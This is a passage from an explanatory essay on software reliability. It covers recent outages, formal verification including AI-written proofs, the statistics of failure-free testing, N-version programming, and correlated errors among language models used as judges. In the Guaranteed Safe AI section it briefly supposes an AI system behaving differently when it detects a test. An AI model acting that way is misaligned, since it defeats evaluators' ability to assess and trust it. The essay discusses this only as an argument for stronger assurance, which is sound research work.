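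The NSA's outage fits the explanation best. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that Clayton attributed the outage to patches for a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which could include installing patches but does not suggest an emergency.

The evidence about the banks is indirect. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to both the NSA and the banking outages. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), which relays that report, cites an unnamed congressional official as saying that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. JPMorgan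 said publicly that a software bug had affected a hardware system on its own premises, and that other banks had slow transactions only when they dealt with Chase, according to Bussewitz and Sweet's *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). A patch could have introduced that bug, but the bank did not say so.

The fault behind Microsoft's outage was in an update that was itself a fix, but the update dated from July, so a rush of patches in November did not introduce the fault. Microsoft also says the fault was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and absent from standard Windows, so it was not in the patches that ordinary customers were installing.

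The air traffic failure, the most disruptive of the six for travellers, came from a router installation rather than a security patch. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports what Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress. Technicians tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, a flaw in a fibre-optic line again made the router hard to configure, but a technician forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread across the network and made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights.

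The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. It said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, so the failure seems to have required conditions absent at those sites. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the router's software. Clayton's explanation covers this case only in its broader form, which includes upgrades as well as patches. Warner's point about AI and vulnerabilities does not apply here.

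Less is known about the other two outages. According to Tucker and Toropin, Apple said that its outage followed an internal update but did not say whether the update concerned security. United lost several pilot applications for about 30 minutes, Deutscher reports, and gave no detailed cause. Such a short disruption might have received little attention in another week, so the run of outages may have looked more unusual than it was.

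In at least four of the six cases, the failure followed a change to the system or happened during maintenance. This supports the well-known claim that changes cause outages. Gunawi and colleagues found that upgrades were the most common identified cause of outages in their study of cloud services. Direct evidence that an AI-driven surge in security patches caused this particular run of outages exists only for the NSA and perhaps the banks, and it comes from officials and unnamed sources rather than technical reports. A proper test would compare how often patches caused outages before and after the surge, but nobody has published those figures.

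Delaying patches would be risky even if the stronger claim is right. Adams could advise IBM's customers to wait for a problem before installing a fix because ordinary use would almost never trigger the rarest faults. An attacker, however, can trigger such a fault on purpose. Still, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 and knew of attacks on only 1,363 of them, according to The Straits Times. If engineers could reliably predict which faults attackers would use, they could fix those at once and test the other patches properly.

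## When can failures be ruled out by proof?

A program can pass a million tests and still fail on the next input. In formal verification, engineers reason about the code in general terms, so a single proof can cover every input.

Java's old search routine could overflow because it found the middle of a range by adding the two ends. A repaired version calculates low + (high − low)/2, rounded down. Suppose the specification requires the result to lie between low and high, assuming that both are whole numbers from 0 to 2,147,483,647 and that low is no greater than high. About 2.3 × 10^18 pairs meet this assumption, so testing them at a billion a second would take 73 years. The proof takes three steps:

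1. The difference high − low is between 0 and 2,147,483,647, so it does not overflow.
2. Half of it, rounded down, is between 0 and high − low.
3. Adding that to low gives a number between low and high, so the addition does not overflow either.

The same argument fails on the original code, because nothing guarantees that low + high fits.

In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI model writes the steps in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks each one. If the kernel accepts the proof, the code satisfies the specification for every input that the assumptions allow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof they produce.

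A proof's assumptions still have to be true. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contains a proof that a search routine is correct, but the routine has the same overflow fault. The proof assumed that whole numbers could grow without limit. A proof checker would not necessarily have caught this, because proofs about unlimited numbers can also be valid.

### Exploring every state of a design

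In model checking, an engineer describes a design as a set of states and the steps between them, and a program called a model checker visits every state the design can reach. In each state, it checks rules such as "nobody sells the same seat twice".

Suppose two booking processes each check that the last seat is free and then sell it. Their four steps can happen in six orders, and in four of them, both processes sell the seat. A model checker would find such an order and print its steps.

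The 184,756 ways to interleave two ten-step processes pass through only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions. A model checker records the states it has visited, so its work depends on the number of different states rather than the number of possible orders. Messages and memory contents multiply the states, so engineers usually check a reduced design with a few servers and customers. This can still reveal a lot, since nearly all the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied needed no more than three machines.

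In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), Newcombe, Rath and colleagues described how Amazon's engineers wrote designs in TLA+, a language for describing systems mathematically. When the engineers checked the design of DynamoDB, they found a fault that could lose data if certain failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. Reviews and extensive testing had missed the fault, which took at least 35 steps to trigger.

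A model checker examines the design, so it can't catch mistakes programmers make when they turn the design into code. Newcombe and colleagues also had no feasible way to predict whether a real system's performance would collapse under load, as Amazon's EC2 service did in October 2025. The collision between two DNS Enactors that preceded the EC2 collapse is much better suited to model checking. A model with two Enactors, a few plans and a clean-up step would be enough to reproduce the collision.

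### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Proofs about real code used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, its developers finished proving that the C code does only what the specification permits, which rules out many kinds of fault, including crashes and memory errors. While doing so, they found more than 140 bugs in the C code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C.

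In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported a much larger project, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

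Claude started from the libraries' existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. It proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs assume that each program runs in a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory, and includes all its code in one file. They also rely on mathematical models of Linux and of a RISC-V processor.

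Such a proof would rule out the image parser's crash on a single number. It would not rule out a fault that silently swaps red and blue, because the oracle problem remains and no assertion in the harness checks the colours. The proof covers only the code that the harness calls. Most servers and phones use other kinds of processor, and the compiler generates different machine code for those, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

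Some of the proofs are about code in which Claude had first found and patched bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. The kernel checks the proofs, so people don't have to read them all, but somebody still has to make sure that the theorem and the models behind it describe the right thing.

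This can still be a lot of work. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the machine code behind the Signal messaging protocol. One of these is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people must trust. Those specifications and rules are three times as long as the C code of seL4.

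Automatic tools can also prove simpler properties in bulk. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a tool that generated 16,748 checks for functions in the standard library of the Rust programming language. It verified 11,970 of them, which ruled out certain memory errors and other undefined behaviour in the code they covered. A check it could not verify does not necessarily mean the code has a fault.

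### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |
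| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server expected a whole request in one read, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

One of Chapar's bugs shows how software can fail despite a valid proof when one of the proof's assumptions is false. A customer stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second customer reads the request and stores "Reply" under another key. Meanwhile, the network delivers a second copy of the "NA" message, and a server applies it again. A third customer sees the reply but finds "NA" where the request should be. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the code sent messages over UDP, which can lose or duplicate them.

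Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and specifically looked for errors in the protocols. They found none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked, because mature systems without proofs have many such errors. But the three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to show how often each kind occurs elsewhere. The researchers also built testing tools that focus on the boundary between verified and unverified parts and detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

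A more recent case with the same pattern is lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in the proof language Lean (kirancodes.me). The agents proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for every input under 1 GB. In 105 million runs, fuzzing found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found one in the runtime, the unverified code that every Lean program relies on. It also found a flaw that could make lean-zip stop responding, in a part of the program that the proofs did not cover.

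Faults in proof software can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in how Lean handles text to make it display a bogus short proof of the theorem as correct. The bug was outside the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Checking an important proof with a separate program is an easy precaution against such errors.

Proofs about software are also limited by their assumptions about hardware. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor follows a simplified model, which leaves out the side effects that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks of 2018 used to extract secrets.

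Whether a proof would have prevented the outages of 2023 to 2025 depends on the specification. An attempt to prove that CrowdStrike's program was free of memory errors would have failed, because the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. An attempt to prove that Cloudflare's new proxy never crashed would have failed at the error it didn't handle. But NATS's program was designed to stop rather than send controllers a wrong route, so it could have been proved never to send one and still have stopped. To prevent that outage, the specification would also have needed to require the program to set aside a flight plan it could not process and continue.

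*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying and modelling the system. Testing can help with this. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases.

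### A proof about a network with two units

A trained neural network is also a program, and its operations are simple. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Verifiers prove properties of such a network by calculating limits on what each unit can output, a method called bound propagation.

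Consider a network that classifies images of just two pixels, with brightness a and b:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.4

The label is "cat" if y is positive and "dog" otherwise. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, y is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the label is "cat". To prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.15 cannot alter this label, a verifier can start with simple intervals:

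1. The value of a is between 0.45 and 0.75, and b is between 0.25 and 0.55.
2. Their sum is at least 0.7, so h₁ is at least 0.7.
3. The difference a − b is at most 0.5, so h₂ is at most 0.5.
4. Therefore y is at least 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2.

This does not settle the question, because y might be negative. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs only when a is 0.45, with the highest h₂, which occurs only when a is 0.75.

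Splitting the problem into two cases removes the contradiction. If a is at least b, then y = (a + b) − (a − b) − 0.4 = 2b − 0.4, which is at least 0.1. If a is less than b, then h₂ is zero and y = a + b − 0.4, which is at least 0.3. The label is "cat" in both cases, so the proof is complete.

Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion. Practical verifiers therefore first try a compromise, replacing the bend in ReLU with a straight line above it. The table compares the three methods by the lowest value of y that each allows.

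| Largest change to each pixel | Simple intervals | Straight line | Splitting into cases | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Every method proves the label stable |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Simple intervals fail, but the label is stable |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | −0.25 | −0.1 | The label can change, for example at a = 0.6 and b = 0.15 |

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

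Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Many practical problems are easier. Since 2020, researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025. The table shows some benchmarks from recent rounds.

| Network | Size | Property to prove |
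|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 inputs and about 13,000 weights | The network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching |
| Residual networks that classify images | A few million weights | Changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range does not alter the label |
| Small vision transformers | Two or three layers | The same |
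| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million weights | Changing selected pixels, from one to all of them, does not alter the label |

The best tools can settle all or nearly all the collision-avoidance queries, either with a proof or with an input that breaks the rule, but they run out of time on some of the image queries. A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard its queries are to settle, since a query about VGG-16 is far easier if only one pixel may change. Language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, and their inputs are pieces of text rather than pixel values that can change slightly.

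Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly. By 2024, the best networks trained for verification provably labeled only about 35% of images correctly under every change of up to 8/255 to each pixel value.

Randomized smoothing works with larger networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, has the network label each copy, and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used it on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and guaranteed a correct label for 49% of test images even if the images were changed slightly. The guarantee applies to the majority vote rather than to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because it depends on sampling.

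Proofs about neural networks also hold only under their assumptions. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found altered images that networks labeled differently from the originals, even though a verifier had declared the networks stable. The verifier had missed these cases because it assumed exact arithmetic, while computers round the results of their calculations.

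### Why nobody can prove that an answer is harmless

The property in the cat example is that the network must give the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε. This definition is exact, and a computer can evaluate every term in it. The property is also quite narrow, since it doesn't require the original label to be right and may not cover a slightly rotated photograph, where many pixels can change by more than ε.

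The property "the answer is harmless" has no such definition. Whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a medicine, and someone planning a poisoning may ask for it in the same words. A developer could make the property exact by defining an answer as harmless if a particular classifier gives it a low risk score. But the proof would then be only about the score, and the classifier is itself a learned system that can be wrong.

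Some useful properties of AI agents have exact definitions and can be proved without analyzing the network. Suppose an agent can delete files only through a small program that is meant to refuse requests to delete anything outside one folder. A proof that the program always refuses those requests holds whatever the model generates. The agent could still delete the wrong file inside the folder.

### Guaranteed safe AI

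*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such proofs to the effects of AI systems on the world. This approach needs a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in the model or limits the probability that it doesn't. A powerful AI system could write a plan together with its proof, and people could accept the plan without trusting the system. Supporters argue that tests cannot provide this assurance, especially if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. The software proofs of 2026 strengthen their case, because they show that AI can now do much of the proof-writing that used to make this approach impractical.

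Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof concerns symbols, and that the physical world is too complex and too poorly measured for strong guarantees about it. Proving that a new drug will harm nobody, for example, would require an accurate model of every patient's body. Supporters can reply that a model may include uncertainty and that the first uses can be narrow. But if the model allows for enough uncertainty, it may be impossible to prove that any useful action is safe. Experience with verified software also supports the critics, since Chapar's developers had a wrong model of a computer network, which is far simpler than a human body. The approach is more promising where engineers built the environment themselves, as with a chip design or a program with limited permissions.

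## How much failure-free operation shows that failures are rare?

Most programs have no proof of correctness, so their operators rely on a record of running without failures. Such a record puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, but that limit is higher than many people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program has handled n requests without a failure. The requests were a random sample of real use, and each had the same chance p of causing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1−p)^n. If p were large, the record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians therefore look for the value of p at which that luck becomes a one-in-twenty event:

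(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about 3.0 and p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, then, the failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the limit is 1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

The 95% confidence level means that a program with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that the failure rate is below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible different rates were before the trials.

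The program that prepares flight plans for UK controllers had processed over 15 million plans by August 2023. According to NATS, it had caused no delays since entering service in September 2018. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 5 million. At about 3 million plans a year, that is one failure every 20 months. So the clean record never ruled out a stoppage like the one that came after five years.

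The record was also weaker evidence than it looked. The version that failed was only about two years old, so it had handled roughly 6 million plans, which is consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 failures a year. Littlewood recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after every repair, because a repair can add a fault that the earlier record could not have revealed. NATS also measured failures by delays, so a wrong result that delayed nobody would not have counted.

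In 1993, Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini expressed the same limitation as a prediction. They calculated that a system that has run for a certain time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving for that long again. A simple way to get this result is to assume that every failure rate was equally plausible at the start. The chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is then t₀/(t₀ + t). On that assumption, a system that has run for five years without failing has a one-in-six chance of failing within the next year.

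### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to software that people's lives depend on. They used a typical requirement that the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight be at most 10^−9. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10^10 hours. The table shows how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
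|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

By the rule of three, a clean test that established the requirement with 95% confidence would take three times as long.

Reliability growth models estimate how reliable a program has become from the failures that programmers find while debugging it, so they don't help once failures are too rare to supply that data. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one repair to 0.08% after six. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the rate to about a quarter, so a program receiving ten inputs a second would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But when a program fails a quarter as often, its next bug takes four times as long to appear, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

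Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion for systems with less strict reliability requirements. To show with 99% confidence that a safety system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure. To show that it fails no more than once in 10,000, they need about 46,000. The reactor shutdown software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was originally required to meet the 1-in-10,000 level. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only the 1-in-1,000 level, and engineers found that this was enough when they re-examined the safety of the whole plant.

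These results limit how much reliability engineers can demonstrate before a system enters service, but the system may be much more reliable than they can show. Littlewood points out that the software in some recent aircraft has been as reliable as claimed. Nobody could have established that by testing beforehand.

### Systems that are slow to use but quick to test

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Let K be the number of inputs a system receives per hour, R the time needed to test one input, t the length of a mission and P the acceptable chance of failure during it. The expected testing time is then

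R × K × t / P

A flight controller receives ten inputs a second, so its K is large and can't be reduced. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years of testing to show that it meets the same requirement. A system that receives one input a day needs 16 months, and one that receives one a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers need extra time to check the answers.

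Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should measure reliability wherever feasible. At the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, an automated system ran and checked 320 tests of a control algorithm per second on each processor core. A program whose whole input is three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core computer could test at that speed in less than four hours. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, 4.61 million tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million.

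Even a rough estimate of a software failure probability can change which part of a system engineers work on first. Suppose a machine is safe as long as part C works and at least one of A and B works. A is software, B fails with a probability of 10^−2, and C fails with a probability of 10^−5. If engineers assume that A practically never fails, C looks like the weak point. But if the evidence only supports a failure probability of 10^−2 for A, then A and B fail together with a probability of 10^−4, assuming independence. That is ten times the risk from C, so the engineers should work on A or B first.

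Ashmore hardly disagrees with Butler and Finelli about the numbers. Ashmore defends claims of about one failure in a million demands, and concedes that the millions of hours of testing a continuously running system would need are barely plausible. Butler and Finelli reject claims thousands of times stronger than those Ashmore defends.

### Do language models fall under the exception?

A language model looks like a good candidate for this kind of testing, because its developer can run thousands of identical copies at once, while one customer may use it only a few times a day. Suppose an AI agent carries out one task a day, and its owner wants the chance of a certain failure to stay below 1% a year. The failure rate must then be below about 1 in 36,500 tasks, and showing this takes about 110,000 tasks without that failure. A thousand copies could complete them by running 110 tasks each.

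Suppose, however, that a developer has a million customers who each give the agent one task a day. Showing that the agent fails less than once a day on average then takes three million tests without a failure, which equals three days of the service's entire traffic. Showing that it fails less than once a year on average takes three years of traffic. In general, showing that a period of use will bring fewer than one failure on average takes three times that much failure-free use. Running copies of the agent in parallel speeds up testing, but the service also runs copies in parallel, so testers gain no advantage. Only methods that can estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures at that rate could avoid this problem.

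Testers must also decide whether the software passed each of those tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires them to detect every failure if they use this kind of statistics. If a reviewer misses half of the failures at random, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If the reviewer can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, a clean record gives no evidence about how often it occurs. That risk is greater for a contract summary than for a program that only opens or closes a valve.

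Trials are also easy to count wrongly. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that one trial of an operating system is everything that happens between starting the computer and shutting it down, because earlier events can affect later ones. By the same reasoning, one trial of an agent is a whole task rather than a single step. If the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, even the tasks may not be independent. When the developer replaces the model, the count starts again from zero.

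### What earlier evidence can add

Bayesian statistics can combine a program's test results with what an engineer has learned by inspecting it carefully. The method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the tests, and updates it with the results. But few people can honestly state a complete prior, and one chosen for convenience may make the program look more reliable than it is.

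In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only partial beliefs rather than a full prior, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. The method then uses the prior that supports the reliability claim least among all those consistent with these beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no fault that could ever cause a failure, and has no opinion on how often it fails if it does have one. After n clean trials, how likely is a failure in the next n? A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and an extremely rare one will probably stay hidden next time too, so the worst case lies in between. If a faulty program has a chance u of passing n trials, the chance of a failure in the next n is

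0.1 × u(1 − u) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

This reaches its maximum of 2.6% when u is about 0.49. The same calculation gives 17% for an assessor who is only 50% confident. Both are far lower than the 50% that follows from treating all failure rates as equally plausible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case chances of this kind for future operation and applies them to safety-critical software.

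But most of the improvement comes from the prior. Before any tests, the assessor who was 90% confident put the chance of the program ever failing at 10% or less. The tests reduced this to 2.6% for the next n trials. The method is therefore a good answer to the complaint that testing ignores other knowledge, but its claim depends on whether the initial 90% confidence was justified.

A machine-checked proof is probably the best basis for being 90% confident that a certain failure can never happen, provided it also covers the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in verified systems. Littlewood considers a careful development process necessary but finds little data on how reliable the resulting software is. Nobody has a comparable basis for such confidence about language models.

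### Ariane 5 and the wrong record

A long failure-free record and a good prior can both become useless if the program moves to a new setting. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course after about 40 seconds, at a height of 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured its position and movement. Their software included an alignment function inherited from Ariane 4. As BTW Media recounts, the function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The conversion raised an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The rocket lost its guidance.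 ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) says the nozzles then swung to an extreme position and turned the rocket sharply off its path.

The function had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It kept running because Ariane 4 had needed it to, and the developers wanted both rockets to share the same software. According to the Board's findings, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39*, the developers had protected other conversions in the same part of the code but not this one. They had also left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, and they tested the whole control system with simulated output from the units instead of running the real ones.

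No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have revealed the problem, because none of them produced such values. The rule of three applies only to the operational profile that supplied the trials. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution of inputs must be identical to the past one, "not merely similar". They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular input switches it into maintenance mode. If that input never occurred in the old setting but does in the new one, the earlier record contains no sign of this behavior.

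Some reliability claims can hold even if the new inputs don't exactly match the old profile. If a share d of the new inputs comes from outside that profile and the rest follows it, the failure rate can rise by at most d. An operator who needs only 99% reliability can therefore tolerate a few unfamiliar inputs in every thousand. If the claim is one failure in a million, those same few inputs could make the failure rate thousands of times higher than claimed.

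### Can redundancy replace testing?

Ariane 5's two inertial units ran the same software and failed for the same reason, about one data cycle apart. Like the backup at NATS, the second unit didn't help. A natural remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs for the same job, and the system runs them side by side and takes a majority vote of their outputs.

If the versions failed independently, voting would make failures much rarer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶). The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together, which has a probability of about 3p², or 3 in a trillion. A few million tests of each version would then support a claim of a failure rate too low to test directly.

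In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The two groups had no contact with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Versions failed on the same input much more often than they would if failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

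Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs because people tend to make similar mistakes, and also because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 999 inputs in 1,000 are so easy that no version fails, while half of all versions fail on the remaining one. A single version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 4 million, but they actually do so on 1 in 4,000, a thousand times as often. This happens even if the teams never influence each other.

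Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. The experiment used a small program written by students, so it does not show how strongly failures would be correlated across versions of flight software written by professionals. But other researchers confirmed that the independence assumption does not hold, and anyone who wants to multiply the versions' failure probabilities needs evidence that the failures are independent.

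There is less dispute over whether voting is useful. Burns and Littlewood note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that even in this experiment, voting among three versions brought a considerable benefit on average. Some aircraft and railway systems that use different versions have also proved very reliable in service.

Voting cannot replace the tests. If versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure, so the experiment would seem to support the figure of 10 billion. Testers therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program.

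### Programs written by AI

Independent versions used to be expensive, but coding agents can now produce dozens cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, combining 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the same 200-case entry test. On a million random inputs, two or more of them failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

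Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. Voting either removed the observed failures completely or gave almost no protection, as one would expect if many of the programs shared the same few faults. An engineer who picks three versions can't know in advance which result to expect.

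Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

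### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Developers often have one model check another, or ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. This works well only if the models tend to be wrong about different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

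Part of this agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would agree more than a third of the time. A few questions in such collections also have a wrong official answer. Two good models would both answer these questions correctly and be marked as making the same error, which may explain some of the link with accuracy.

But shared errors do make voting less reliable. On questions about Colombian law, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, a figure inflated by lucky guesses, but nobody could tell which one without the answer key. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026),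 which covers 67 models, reports almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong, but it does report some when the models had to write their own answers to the same material. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get those questions right.

Extra judges add little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 or so items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

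*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a still higher figure for forecasting, an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from different companies. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the gap could partly reflect different questions.

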